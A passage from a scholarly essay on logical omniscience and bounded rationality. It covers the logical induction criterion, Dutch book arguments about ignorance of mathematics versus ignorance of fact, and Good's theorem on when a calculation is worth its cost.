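This is never below −$0.95, so the trader's possible losses are limited. The number of shares it buys has no upper limit. If it bought only a finite number in total, then from some day on its remaining purchases would add up to less than half a share. But it would eventually confirm the proofs of everything it had bought before that day, which would free it to buy more than half a share the next time the price fell below 90 cents. It would then do so, which is a contradiction.

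The proof does not establish how soon the reasoner must learn, and learning could take a very long time. Suppose the proof of φₙ appears on day 10ⁿ⁻¹, which is day 10 for φ₂ and day 100 for φ₃. If every price is just under 90 cents and the simple strategy buys a share of φ₂ on day 2, it makes about 10 cents on day 10. It then buys φ₁₀ and makes another 10 cents when the proof appears on day one billion. The third 10 cents arrives on a day whose number has a billion digits. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose their traders to keep the proofs easy and that a cleverer one would make money faster. But no matter how long it runs, a trader that has to wait for the proofs can collect only as fast as the deductive process produces them.

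### How the criterion differs from the classical one

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, call the traders "computable bookies" and present the criterion as a weakened ban on Dutch books. It changes several parts of the classical requirement at once:

| | Classical coherence | Logical induction criterion |
|---|---|---|
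| Who the bookie is | anyone, with any knowledge and unlimited computing power | an efficient program that reacts continuously to prices |
| Which cases count | all logically possible valuations | all valuations that truth tables and the theorems published so far leave open |
| What counts as a fault | any bets that lose in every case, however little | a bookie's gains without limit, while its possible losses stay limited |
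| Over what period | a single moment | all days together |
| Can a program comply, for arithmetic? | no | yes |

An efficient program can still contain a single fact that the reasoner does not know. For example, ten short programs can each bet on a different value for the millionth digit of pi, and one of them must be right. If the reasoner prices each value at 10 cents until the process publishes the digit, that program gains 90 cents on every share it bought. Its total gain is finite, because her price is correct from then on. To exploit her, a program needs an endless supply of such facts, and since it can contain only finitely many, it needs an efficient method of finding more. Hacking also wanted to excuse losses to a bookie who merely knew more, but he did it by comparing what the two people know. The logical induction criterion instead allows such losses as long as the bookie has no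 efficient way to keep finding facts that the reasoner does not know. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), which proposes training language models against bookies with limited computing power, cites the criterion as an earlier definition of rational credence in terms of such bookies.

The criterion is stricter than classical coherence in one respect, because a trader can exploit the reasoner without ever being sure of a profit. Suppose the axioms neither prove nor refute φ, and the reasoner's price for it falls towards 0. A trader buys one share when the price first drops below 1/2, another when it drops below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. It spends less than a dollar in total, and loses that money if φ is false. But some open valuation always makes φ true, and in that valuation the value of its holdings grows without limit, so the reasoner fails the criterion. A classically coherent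 bettor may give φ credence 0, because nobody can force her to lose. In this respect the criterion is closer to strict coherence, which forbids bets that a person might lose and could never win.

The change of period makes the criterion much more lenient. If the reasoner prices φ and "not φ" at 60 cents each, anyone can sell her both for $1.20 and owe her only a dollar. She loses 20 cents, but one such mistake wouldn't violate the criterion. Neither would a million days of nonsensical prices, since any trader's gains over a million days are finite. So the criterion applies to how she sets her prices over the long run and, unlike the classical argument, never rules out a particular credence on a particular day.

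This gives a different answer to the puzzle of the guesser, who becomes certain of a digit picked at random. Like Hacking's axioms, the logical induction criterion permits a single guess of this kind. But suppose every day she guesses a new digit of pi, further out than the last, and prices her guess at a full dollar. A trader can sell her one share of each guess. It receives a dollar for each share and never owes more than a dollar on it, so it cannot lose money. It gains a dollar whenever she guesses wrong, so it exploits her if she keeps guessing wrong.

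## What logical induction guarantees and what it leaves open

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted in a reasoner who is unsure about logic. They designed the logical induction criterion around only two of them: a program can compute the reasoner's prices, and no efficient trader can exploit them. A reasoner who keeps guessing digits of pi and prices every guess at a full dollar fails this criterion. They then proved that ten of the other properties follow from it. The theorems hold for every logical inductor, whatever algorithm produces its prices, but nearly all of them describe the long run.

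Five properties remain. One is Gaifman's condition on generalisations, which no computable prices can meet while also approaching coherence. Two concern practical use. The known algorithm is far too slow, and nobody can direct it to the question that matters for a decision. For the last two, Garrabrant and colleagues consider it unclear whether logical induction gives sensible answers about what would follow if a theorem were false, and whether it lets old evidence support a new theory, which was Garber's problem.

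### Where prices settle

The price of every sentence φ approaches a limit, written P∞(φ). If the price kept dropping below 40 cents and climbing above 60 cents forever, a trader could exploit the reasoner by repeatedly buying one share below 40 cents and selling it above 60. The trader would gain at least 20 cents each time and would never risk more than 40 cents, because it would never hold more than one share.

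These limits obey the axioms of probability, and the proof uses the classical Dutch books, repeated every day. If the limiting prices violated additivity for two incompatible sentences, for example, a trader could wait until the deductive process had published enough to show the incompatibility, and then make the same sure gain every day.

P∞ is therefore a coherent prior over the sentences of arithmetic, and a program can approach it in the limit. Like Demski's prior, it violates Gaifman's condition, so a logical inductor can become certain of every instance of a generalisation but not of the generalisation itself.

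Theorems have a limiting price of 1 and refutable sentences a limiting price of 0. A sentence that the axioms leave undecided always ends up strictly between the two. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that there is a fixed positive number C such that

P∞(φ) ≥ C × 2⁻ᵏ

for every sentence φ that the axioms do not refute, where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ. Sentences with a short description therefore keep more credence. The same formula, applied to the negation, keeps the price of an unproved sentence away from 1.

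A similar guarantee covers theories with infinitely many axioms, such as standard set theory. If a reasoner who starts with pure logic gave each axiom an independent credence of 1/2, her credence that all of them hold would be 0. A logical inductor with the same starting point has a positive limiting credence that they all hold, provided they are consistent.

Convergence is a weak guarantee for sentences that the axioms prove or refute, since a reasoner could satisfy it by pricing every sentence at 0 and raising the price to a dollar only when a proof appeared. The more interesting theorems concern prices before a proof appears.

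### Prices that run ahead of proofs

If an efficient program can list the theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, the repeated Dutch book against a slow learner forces the price of φₙ on day n towards a dollar. Suppose the proof of φₙ appears on day 10ⁿ⁻¹. A reasoner who has learned the pattern by day 10 then prices φ₁₀ near a dollar almost a billion days before anyone proves it. Garrabrant and colleagues compare her to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received a stream of unproved results from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the later ones before he had proved them.

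The guarantee depends little on pairing the nth sentence with the nth day. If a program can efficiently list all the theorems, it can also efficiently list every second one, so the reasoner must also learn to price φ₂ₙ near a dollar by day n. The same holds for the sentences numbered n² and n³. By another theorem, for all large enough n, the price of φₙ stays near a dollar on every day after day n.

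Similar theorems cover sentences that the reasoner cannot yet settle. The slow program P, as before, always prints 0, 1 or 2. She may have no idea which number it prints on input n, but her prices for the three possibilities on day n must add up to nearly a dollar once n is large enough. If they kept adding up to $1.10, a trader could sell her one share of each, wait for the answer, and gain 10 cents every time.

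The general theorem covers any linear relationship between truth values that an efficient program can write down. For example, a program might list groups of seven sentences in which exactly three are true, though it is hard to tell which three. The reasoner's prices for each group must eventually add up to about 3. As she learns more, one price may drop to 0 and others may rise, but the total must stay close to 3. This is classical coherence for relationships that a program can find efficiently, and it applies only from some unspecified day onwards.

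### Ten per cent for a digit of pi

Good and Savage both thought that a credence of about 1/10 in a given value for a remote digit of pi was sensible, although their theories ruled it out. A logical inductor's credences in a list of such claims must approach 1/10 if the list is pseudorandom with that frequency. A list of sentences is *pseudorandom with frequency p* if the fraction of true sentences approaches p, both in the whole list and in every infinite selection that an efficient method could pick out of it, even a method that consults the reasoner's own prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any such list, the inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n approaches p.

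Suppose that one sentence in ten is true and that the reasoner's price for the day's sentence keeps falling below 8 cents. A trader can buy a share on those days, provided it already knows the outcome of every share it bought before. This buying rule is an efficient way of selecting sentences, so by assumption one in ten of the sentences the trader buys is also true. Each true sentence pays a dollar, so the trader gains more than 2 cents a share on average, and its profit grows without limit.

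A program can compute the nth digit of pi in time polynomial in n, so an efficient program can list the true sentences of the form "the nth digit of pi is 3". By the theorem about lists, the price of the correct digit on day n must then approach a dollar. A price of 10 cents requires digits much further out, so Garrabrant and colleagues use positions given by the Ackermann function. It grows so fast that, on its usual definition, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is too large to write out. The price of "the digit in the nth of these positions is a 7" approaches 10 cents if those digits look random to efficient methods. Nobody has proved that they do, or even that 7 makes up a tenth of pi's digits in the long run.

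The theorem explains the guesser's mistake better than a single Dutch book can. Ten cents is the right price because it matches how often similar claims are true, and a trader can profit from any other price the reasoner keeps returning to.

A running score doesn't always show how well the reasoner is doing. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine sentences that come in blocks, each ten times as long as the last. All the sentences in a block are true if one very remote digit of pi is even, and false otherwise. A sensible price for each sentence is 50 cents. But at the end of a true block, at least 90 per cent of the sentences so far are true, so a reasoner who priced them all at 50 cents looks badly calibrated. Their calibration theorem therefore guarantees that prices will match the frequency of true sentences only if that frequency settles down. If it keeps swinging, the theorem guarantees only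 that the two will repeatedly come close. A separate theorem shows that the prices in this example still approach 50 cents, provided that the digits are hard enough to predict.

### Any price is allowed today

All these guarantees allow any price on a given day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if someone changes a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, the result is still a logical inductor. They give the example of setting every price to 0 on day 23.

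The change makes no difference. If a trader exploits the reasoner with the altered prices, a copy of that trader with those prices written into its code can make the same trades against the original reasoner. The two traders' totals differ only by what they gain or lose on the altered days, which is a fixed sum, so the copy exploits the original reasoner too.

On day 23, a bookie could buy $1 bets on φ and on "not φ" from this reasoner for nothing and collect a dollar. But she is open to a classical Dutch book on every other day too. The algorithm sets only finitely many prices a day and leaves the rest at 0, so infinitely many tautologies always have a price of 0, and a bookie can buy a bet on one of them for nothing. The reasoner then loses everything she has at stake, so her rate of incoherence is as high as it can be every day. Measuring that rate is useful only if one counts just the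 sentences she has priced.

The logical induction criterion does not constrain a reasoner's beliefs over any finite number of days, so nobody can violate it in a lifetime, which is about 29,000 days for someone who lives to eighty.

### How long a logical inductor takes to learn

Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time for their algorithm. They call the running time underspecified because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries out prices. The algorithm is clearly very slow. To price an order that involves k sentences, the market maker has to check every list of prices it tries against all 2ᵏ combinations of truth values, which is more than 10¹⁵ combinations for 50 sentences.

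The proof that the algorithm works does put a ceiling on what each trader can gain. Since the trading firm gains less than 1 dollar in total and loses at most 2 dollars on its other traders, trader number k with a budget of b dollars, whose weight in the firm is 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, can never gain more than

3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars.

Suppose the trader that buys underpriced theorems is number 100 on the list. It risks less than a dollar and gains at least 5 cents on every share it buys. The ceiling on its profit is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars, so it could make about 1.5 × 10³² profitable trades before the reasoner has to stop underpricing theorems. It also has to wait for proofs between trades. Placing it first on the list would lower the ceiling to 12 dollars, or 240 trades, but only a few traders can be near the top.

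A different algorithm might learn faster, but no algorithm can come with a timetable. Suppose a program could take any sentence φ and any margin, and name a day after which the price of φ would stay within that margin of a dollar if φ were a theorem. One could then find out whether φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side:

1. Look for a proof of φ.
2. Look for a margin and a day later than the one named for it, on which the price of φ is further from a dollar than the margin allows.

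No program can compute, for every sentence φ and every margin, a day after which a logical inductor's price for φ will stay within that margin of a dollar if φ is a theorem. If a program could, two searches run in parallel would decide whether φ is a theorem of arithmetic, which no program can do. The first would look for a proof of φ, and the second for a day after some margin's deadline when the price is outside that margin. If φ is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If φ is not a theorem, its limiting price is below a dollar, so only the second succeeds.

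This does not exclude useful bounds for narrower classes of sentences or particular patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues expect that spending more time on each day's prices would reduce the number of days they need to settle, and leave measuring this trade-off to others. They describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and compare it to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. No program can implement that theory exactly, but its approach of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in statistics and machine learning.

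### Which traders count

The guarantees also depend on which traders count as efficient. The polynomial-time cutoff is a convention, and in some ways a generous one. A trader whose program takes n¹⁰⁰ steps on day n counts as efficient, although it would need about 10³⁰ steps on day 2.

Changing which traders are permitted changes what the reasoner ought to believe. With polynomial-time traders, she must learn to price the correct nth digit of pi near a dollar by day n. If all the permitted traders were too slow to compute that digit in time, and it looked random to them, she would have to price each possible value at about 10 cents instead. One can accept this, since what a bounded reasoner ought to believe presumably depends on her resources. But then one needs to know which class of traders matches a given person or program, and the theory has no method for deciding that.

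The known algorithm for logical induction has to simulate a growing number of traders, so it does far more computing than any one of them and isn't bound by their limits. Logical induction protects the reasoner only against opponents who compute much less than she does, whereas Hacking protected the bettor from opponents who knew more than she did.

Garrabrant and colleagues present the freedom to choose their method's inputs as a strength. The method needs only a way of listing possible patterns and a source of established facts, which need not be about logic. If the basic sentences described the pixels in a webcam image, the same algorithm would learn to predict the image and could learn arithmetic at the same time.

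### Whether a long-run standard is enough

A defender of the criterion can argue that we can reasonably require only that a bounded reasoner eventually stop making the same mistake. Any program that prices sentences of arithmetic will miss some logical truths, and a bookie who knows one of them can always beat it. Such a loss may show only that the reasoner has not reached that truth yet. But if a single efficient strategy keeps winning money from her forever, she no longer has that excuse, because she could have discovered the strategy and corrected her prices.

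The Dutch book argument, though, was meant to assess credences held at one time. A gambler who is 90 per cent confident of each horse in a three-horse race, and knows that only one can win, seems to be making a mistake now. Hacking's axioms rule out his credences, but the logical induction criterion does not, and would not later if he never bet on another race. The criterion assesses methods of forming credences rather than the credences themselves, and knowing which methods are rational does not automatically settle which credences are.

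Garrabrant and colleagues have a partial reply. They care about single sentences too, and work with lists because each sentence belongs to many of them. "Program P prints 17 on input 32" belongs to the list "P prints 17 on input n" and also to the list "P prints n on input 32", and the patterns in all these lists bear on its price. But the sentence has a fixed position in each list, and a theorem about what happens for large enough n does not apply specifically to position 32. The reply makes it plausible that a logical inductor will have sensible prices for most sentences people care about, but it does not give a standard for the price of any one sentence.

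One could also require the prices to be coherent each day. When the market maker looks for prices, it cuts the adjusted prices off at 0 and 1, which moves them to the nearest point of a cube. It could instead move them to the nearest point of the convex hull of the valuations still open that day. Brouwer's theorem still guarantees a fixed point, at which the traders gain nothing in any open valuation, and the rest of the proof needs only this. The resulting prices would meet the criterion and, for the sentences being traded, would also be coherent each day relative to truth tables and the theorems published so far. If the rules of the race were among the published sentences, the gambler's credences would then count as a mistake at once.

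This stronger requirement still permits almost any credence where logical relations are unknown. A reasoner who has not computed a remote digit of pi could give one value a credence of 1 today, because she has not yet ruled out the valuation that makes it true. Ruling out such a credence would require an account of how she should move from what she has learned so far to a particular credence. The algorithm produces a particular credence every day from the combined orders of many traders. But Garrabrant and colleagues admit that the way it updates its prices is not very transparent, and they leave open whether there is a more principled account of the individual steps.

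## Whether losing through ignorance of logic differs from losing through ignorance of fact

A logical inductor learns from a stream of established sentences, and its algorithm works the same way whether a theorem prover or a webcam supplies them. The classical Dutch book argument treats the two sources differently. If two bettors each sell a $1 bet for 10 cents, one on a value for the millionth digit of pi and the other on a value for the last digit of the serial number on a banknote in a sealed envelope, and both values are correct, each bettor loses 90 cents. By the classical argument, the first bettor was irrational and the second only lacked information.

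### The case against a difference

Hacking refused to separate facts that people find by reasoning from facts that they find by observation. He pointed to soap films, which people have used to solve problems about minimal areas. To look for the smallest surface bounded by a given curve, anyone can bend a wire into the curve and dip it in soapy water. Surface tension pulls the film into a shape whose area no slight change can reduce, so the film is likely to be the smallest surface. Joseph Plateau studied such films in the nineteenth century, but mathematicians did not prove until around 1930 that a smallest surface exists for every reasonably simple curve.

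A soap film stretched between two equal rings can mislead an experimenter who uses it to find the surface of least area. Once the gap between the rings exceeds about 1.06 times their radius, two flat discs have less area than the film, but the film does not collapse until the gap reaches about 1.33 times the radius. The experimenter therefore has good evidence about a mathematical question but no proof. Someone who has done a long calculation once is in the same position. An intermediate credence seems right for both, but the classical probability axioms forbid it.

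Garber calls the unequal treatment of logical and empirical ignorance "absurd". He thinks that not knowing the least prime above one million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. The prime is 1,000,003. Finding it by hand requires discovering that 1,000,001 is 101 × 9,901 and then trying to divide 1,000,003 by up to 168 smaller primes. Few people would fault someone for not bothering. But the comparison is persuasive partly because the arithmetic is tedious. Someone who had been told what "prime" means and still doubted that 7 is prime would seem confused in a way that someone who didn't know the library's size would not.

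A bettor measures the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle as 48 and 55 centimetres, and has credence 1/2 that the third side is longer than 75. By Pythagoras's theorem it is 73, because 48² + 55² = 73². A bookie who charges her 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is longer than 75 is certain to win. One might call this a Dutch book, since her own measurements determine the answer, but one might equally say that the bookie has inside information, because he has done a calculation that she has not.

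If no principle decides between these descriptions, she can learn to avoid both kinds of loss in the same way. After enough triangles, she will notice from experience that her prices for long third sides are too high. Or she may notice that one bookie keeps winning, infer that he knows something she doesn't, and stop trading with him. She is not guaranteed to avoid losses, but there can be a limit on how much she loses before she learns. On this view, the classical bettor refuses certain bets from the start only because the theory assumes she knows all of logic.

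This argument shows that people can correct logical and empirical mistakes by the same method, but not that the mistakes are of the same kind. A child, for example, may learn by trial and error both that stoves are hot and that 7 + 5 is 12. The triangle is also a mixed case, because the theorem describes Euclidean triangles, and only measurement can show how closely a metal triangle resembles one.

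The difference would also disappear if ignorance of mathematics were ignorance of a fact. On a view associated with Stalnaker, someone who doubts a theorem is ignorant of a fact about language, namely what the sentence stating it means. Elga and Rayo rely on a similar idea when they let a bettor give credence to worlds where people use "and" differently. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, argue that Stalnaker's strategy fails, even when combined with the idea that minds are fragmented. The strategy is certainly strained in simple cases, since the man who cannot say whether 23 × 21 is larger than 26 × 18 can read the numerals and explain what multiplication is.

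### The case for a difference

A person with enough time and memory could work out the digit of pi just by thinking, and with unlimited computing power she could learn every theorem this way. But she could not learn the banknote's serial number unless somebody opened the envelope. This is why Pettigrew can require unlimited minds to know all of logic without requiring them to know all the facts.

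People can in principle cure ignorance of logic by reasoning alone, while they need observation to cure ignorance of fact, but it is hard to turn this into a difference in blame for people with ordinary limits. Opening an envelope to learn what it contains takes a second, whereas William Shanks spent years calculating pi by hand, and the 707 digits he published in 1873 were wrong from the 528th onwards. Anyone who wants the millionth digit today will look it up or run a program, and so will also learn it by observation, from a screen.

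A better argument for a difference concerns where the evidence of the mistake is found. The bookie has to look at the banknote to show that the envelope bettor's price was wrong. But if another bettor has credence 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all of them are, he needs only her list of prices to find fault with her, because the mistake is in her own commitments. Mahtani (2015) turns this argument into a test in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*.

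### Losing whatever the words mean

Mahtani begins with a fault in the usual test for a guaranteed loss. Under this test, a bettor is incoherent if, with her credences held fixed, she loses however the rest of the world varies. Charlotte has credence 0.75 that London is a capital city, but she is only 80 per cent sure that this is her credence. A bookie pays her 80 pence for a bet that pays him £1 if her credence is 0.75. Since her credence is held fixed, she loses 20 pence in every variation and so counts as incoherent. Yet Mahtani thinks that a coherent person need not know every truth about herself, just as she need not know her blood group.

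Mahtani's remedy adapts a textbook definition of consistency. An interpretation assigns meanings to all the words in a language except logical ones such as "all" and "not". A set of sentences is consistent if they are all true under some interpretation. "All pencils are fish" is ridiculous but consistent, because it would be true if "pencils" meant cats and "fish" meant mammals. But no interpretation makes both it and "there is a pencil that is not a fish" true. Similarly, Mahtani calls a bettor incoherent if and only if the bettor would accept a set of bets that loses money under every interpretation of the sentences bet on.

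Mahtani imagines a bookie who may know any fact about the world but sees only the logical form of the sentences that the bettor has priced. He can still beat the person with inconsistent credences about whales, because that person pays £1.10 for two bets, exactly one of which pays £1 whatever "whales" and "mammals" mean. But the bookie cannot be sure of beating Charlotte. If "credence" meant "half-credence", defined as half of someone's credence, the claim that her credence is 0.75 would be false and she would keep the 80 pence.

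By the same reasoning, a bettor can be coherent even if she expects her judgment to get worse. Delia has credence 0.7 that kebabs are healthy. She suspects that by ten o'clock she will be drunk and her credence will be 0.9, and she would not defer to that later opinion. A bookie who trades with her both now and at ten can win 4 pence whatever happens. Mahtani finds no incoherence, because the bookie's plan depends on what the sentences about Delia's credences mean.

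Mahtani does not discuss ignorance of mathematics, but her test has consequences for it. Peirce's law is true whatever p and q mean, so the logic student who is unsure of it is incoherent. A credence of 1/10 in the true digit of pi is coherent on its own, because "pi" could have named another number. But suppose a bettor with that credence is also certain of a finite list of axioms that entails the digit. A bookie can sell her a $1 bet on the conjunction of the axioms for a dollar and buy a $1 bet on the digit from her for 10 cents. No interpretation makes the axioms true and the claim about the digit false, so she loses at least 90 cents under every interpretation.

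Two people who know equally little about the digit may therefore receive opposite verdicts, because only one of them has opinions about the axioms. That makes sense if the test is whether a person's commitments fit together. It does not explain why the person with those opinions is at fault for a misfit she could find only by a calculation too long for her. Mahtani's bookie could do that calculation, because he has unlimited powers of deduction even though he does not know what the words mean.

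Mahtani's test also has trouble at the border between logic and fact. "There are at least two things" contains only logical vocabulary, so reinterpreting its words cannot make it false. If a deluded bettor has credence 0.6 in it, a bookie who knows that it is true can buy a £1 bet on it from him for 60 pence and be sure of winning 40 pence. Mahtani thinks that the bettor is deluded but coherent. She suggests that the bookie should perhaps know nothing that rules out a logically possible world. This gives the right answer but takes logical possibility for granted, which she accepts because she does not aim to define it.

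### Pust's two objections

Pust argues in *Dutch Books and Logical Form* that Mahtani's test, which relies on logical form, fails to count some irrational people as incoherent. Rationality seems to require certainty that if one person is taller than another, who is taller than a third, then the first is taller than the third. Suppose a bettor has credence 0.4 that Ann is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Cora, but only 0.2 that Ann is taller than Cora. A bookie who sells her a $1 bet on the first claim for 40 cents and buys one from her on the second for 20 cents makes at least 20 cents. But if "is taller than" meant "is the mother of", the same bets could win her 80 cents, so she passes the test.

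Mahtani could count more words as logical. Logicians have developed systems for "necessarily", "knows" and "I", and including these words would cover requirements such as being certain that whatever someone knows is true. Pust replies that no such extension will cover everything, and that "nothing is red and green all over" is another example it would leave out.

His other objection is that a richer logic lets the bookie beat Charlotte again. There are logics of credence, and logics in which "my" and "now" have fixed meanings. In such a logic, the formula for "London is a capital city" appears in Charlotte's list both on its own and inside the formula for "my credence now that London is a capital city is 0.75". Without knowing what the formula means, the bookie can see that it is the same in both places, read her credence in it from the list, and bet that she has misjudged that credence.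 Mahtani could reject this richer logic, but she would then have fewer ways to answer the first objection.

Pust concludes that Dutch books test a person's grasp of truths that can be known by introspection or reason alone. This standard includes "I exist", which is not a necessary truth, and the digit of pi, which can be found without an experiment. It excludes "water is H₂O", which is necessary on many accounts but took chemistry to discover. The standard gives the asymmetry a clear basis, but it is a standard for an ideal reasoner. What a person can reach by reason alone depends on how long she can reason, which was Hacking's complaint about the demand for omniscience.

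### When a bet on a theorem pays

The result of a bet on a mathematical sentence is fixed before anyone makes the bet, but so are the results of many ordinary bets. Mahtani describes Betty, who pays 50 pence for a £1 bet on heads after a coin has landed tails, without having seen it. Her loss was already settled when she paid, but nobody calls her incoherent. A digit of pi, unlike the coin's landing, could not have been different, but on many accounts the same is true of Hesperus being Phosphorus, which people could once reasonably doubt.

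If a bet pays only when somebody discovers the answer, as Hacking proposed, a bet on a theorem becomes a bet on an ordinary event. Whether anyone proves Goldbach's conjecture by 2040 depends on mathematicians, their tools and their luck, so someone who loses that bet loses through ignorance of fact, as she would on a horse race. But the price no longer measures her credence in the conjecture. She may be nearly sure that it is true and still pay almost nothing for the bet, because she expects no proof by 2040.

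One could repair this by refunding all bets if the question is still unsettled at the deadline. The prices of bets on the conjecture and on its negation must then add up to a dollar again, since exactly one of them wins unless both are refunded. But these prices can still be far from her credences. Suppose her credence in Goldbach's conjecture is 0.9. She thinks a proof by the deadline has a 1 per cent chance if the conjecture is true, and a counterexample has a 20 per cent chance if it is false. Her credence that the conjecture will be proved by the deadline is then 0.009, and her credence that it will be refuted is 0.02. Her fair price for a bet on the conjecture that pays a dollar is therefore 0.009/0.029, or about 31 cents.

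A bet on a digit of pi or the size of a product is usually easy to settle, because someone can run a known procedure to find the answer before paying. Logical induction handles unsettled questions by valuing a trader's holdings in every case that the published theorems leave open. This is enough to decide whether a trader exploits the reasoner, but a bet on a conjecture that stays open forever never pays out.

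Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane doubt that bets make clear sense once a theory restricts the logic. Their example of 2/π, which is about 0.637, shows the difficulty. Hacking's axioms and Garber's calculator both allow a case in which 2/π lies between 0.7 and 0.8, and the bettor's coherence depends on what she would win in that case, even though it cannot arise. By full arithmetic, a $1 bet on that interval is worth nothing, and a $1 bet on the interval from 0.6 to 0.7 is worth $1. So it is unclear what she is trading when she buys the first bet for 10 cents.

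The most natural reply is that she understands the bet through its rule of payment: someone computes 2/π to two decimal places and pays a dollar if the result is between 0.7 and 0.8. She can follow that rule without knowing its outcome or picturing an impossible world. Betty understands her bet on the coin in the same way. This reply works for any question that a computation will settle, but it fails for a conjecture that may stay open, because the rule may never determine whether to pay.

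A theorist could instead settle bets using only the steps available within a limited set of sentences, as in Gaifman's local algebras. But then a bet whose answer lies beyond those steps can't be settled, even if it is on an easy sum, just as a bet on an open conjecture can't be.

### What would settle the disagreement

Observing people will not by itself settle whether the two kinds of loss differ. Schwarz points out in *Logical omniscience* that "credence" is a theoretical term, and that the evidence against logical omniscience consists of things like a customer miscounting his change and complaining to the cashier. The customer made a mistake, but whether to describe it as a wrong credence in a sum, a lapse of attention or a false belief about the coins depends on the theory.

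A fairer test would compare the two kinds of ignorance with everything else equal. Suppose one sealed envelope contains the millionth digit of pi and another contains the last digit of a serial number, and we offer $1 bets on both to someone who cannot compute the first. She should price each possible digit at about 10 cents in both cases. If her ten prices for either envelope add up to $1.10, anyone can exploit the mistake without opening the envelope. If a stranger offers to buy heavily on one digit, she should suspect that he has looked inside or calculated the answer. Anyone who defends an asymmetry between the two kinds of ignorance needs to name a decision, or a way of learning, for which she should treat the envelopes differently.

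The obvious candidate for a difference is that a faster computer may let her work out what is in the first envelope but not the second. A standard that ignores limits on computing will therefore treat the two cases differently. The disagreement depends on whether she should be judged by the computing power she has or by unlimited power.

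## Whether a theory of rational belief can count the cost of thinking

If we judge a bettor by the computing power she has, a theory of rational belief should specify when a calculation is worth the effort. Savage suspected that accounting for this effort would lead to paradox, though he could not prove it. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he had considered treating a calculation as an act that a person chooses to perform, and had expected this to lead to "fruitless and endless regression".

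### What free information is worth

Good proved in 1967 that getting free information before making a decision never lowers a person's expected payoff. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of this result in an unpublished note by Ramsey and in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

Suppose a question has several possible answers e, to which the person gives credences c(e), and let U(a, e) be the payoff she expects from act a if the answer is e. If she decides now, she has to choose one act for all the answers, so the best she can expect is

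the largest value, over acts a, of the sum of c(e) × U(a, e).

If she learns the answer first, she can choose a different act for each answer, and expects

the sum of c(e) × (the largest value of U(a, e) over acts a).

The second figure cannot be smaller, because for each answer the best act does at least as well as the act she would have chosen without knowing the answer. It is larger if another act would do better given some answer she considers possible.

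Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion false as stated and examines what the proof assumes. One assumption is that finding something out changes nothing else. Suppose a colleague will sell you a $1 bet on a digit of pi for 10 cents, but only while she believes that you haven't calculated the digit. If you calculate it in front of her, you lose the chance to buy the bet. Good also assumed that the person will revise her credences by conditionalization and then choose the best act by the revised credences. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to people who learn something without becoming certain of it. Someone who may have made a mistake in a long calculation is in that position.

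Good's theorem gives a person a reason to do logic only if her credences are spread over several possible results, as Hacking's axioms allow. She should then calculate because she expects to choose better afterwards. This reason differs in kind from the Dutch book argument, which relies on a bookie and a sure loss.

### Hacking's price for a calculation

Hacking applied this reasoning to the man who compares two products of binary numbers, with credence 0.4 that the first is larger, 0.4 that the second is larger and 0.2 that they are equal. Hacking's figures fit an offer of $2 for correctly naming the larger product and $4 for correctly calling them equal. Every guess is then worth 80 cents, since 0.4 × $2 and 0.2 × $4 come to the same amount. If the man calculates first, he will give the right answer whatever it is, so he expects

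0.4 × $2 + 0.4 × $2 + 0.2 × $4 = $2.40.

The answer is therefore worth $1.60 to him. At 25 cents per inference, he should calculate rather than guess if he needs six inferences or fewer, since six cost $1.50 and a seventh would bring the total to $1.75.

This result depends on his credences, which the theory does not require to be sensible. If he had picked "the first is larger" at random and become certain of it, he would expect $2 from answering at once and $2 from calculating, so Good's theorem would give him no reason to calculate.

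The man also has to know how many inferences he will need. For the products 23 × 21 and 26 × 18, written here in decimal, there is a shortcut. Both pairs add up to 44, and of two pairs with the same sum, the pair that is closer together has the larger product. That takes about three inferences, and long multiplication takes more like ten. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that he will finish in three inferences or need ten:

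| Plan | Done in three | Needs ten | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at once | $0.80 | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| Calculate to the end | $1.65 | −$0.10 | $0.775 |
| Try three inferences, then guess if not finished | $1.65 | $0.05 | $0.85 |

If he compared only the first two plans, he would guess, but the third is better than either. A fuller comparison would include plans that stop after one or two inferences or change method halfway.

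### Deciding whether to calculate

Working out which plan is best is itself a calculation. Deciding whether that calculation was worth doing takes further calculation, and so on. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle raised a similar difficulty in 1949, arguing that if people had to reflect intelligently on how to act before they could act intelligently, nobody could ever start. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, counts this regress among the paradoxes that a theory of limited agents must resolve. Mongin, in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, treats the regress as a reason to doubt that optimising is always rational.

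A theory that takes the time and effort of thinking into account will sometimes recommend acting without thinking, for example to a goalkeeper facing a penalty kick. If the goalkeeper consulted the theory first, he would already have disobeyed this advice by the time he received it. So people cannot consult such a theory before every act without sometimes violating it. They can still use it to judge afterwards whether the goalkeeper thought for the right length of time, and Savage's worry doesn't apply to that use.

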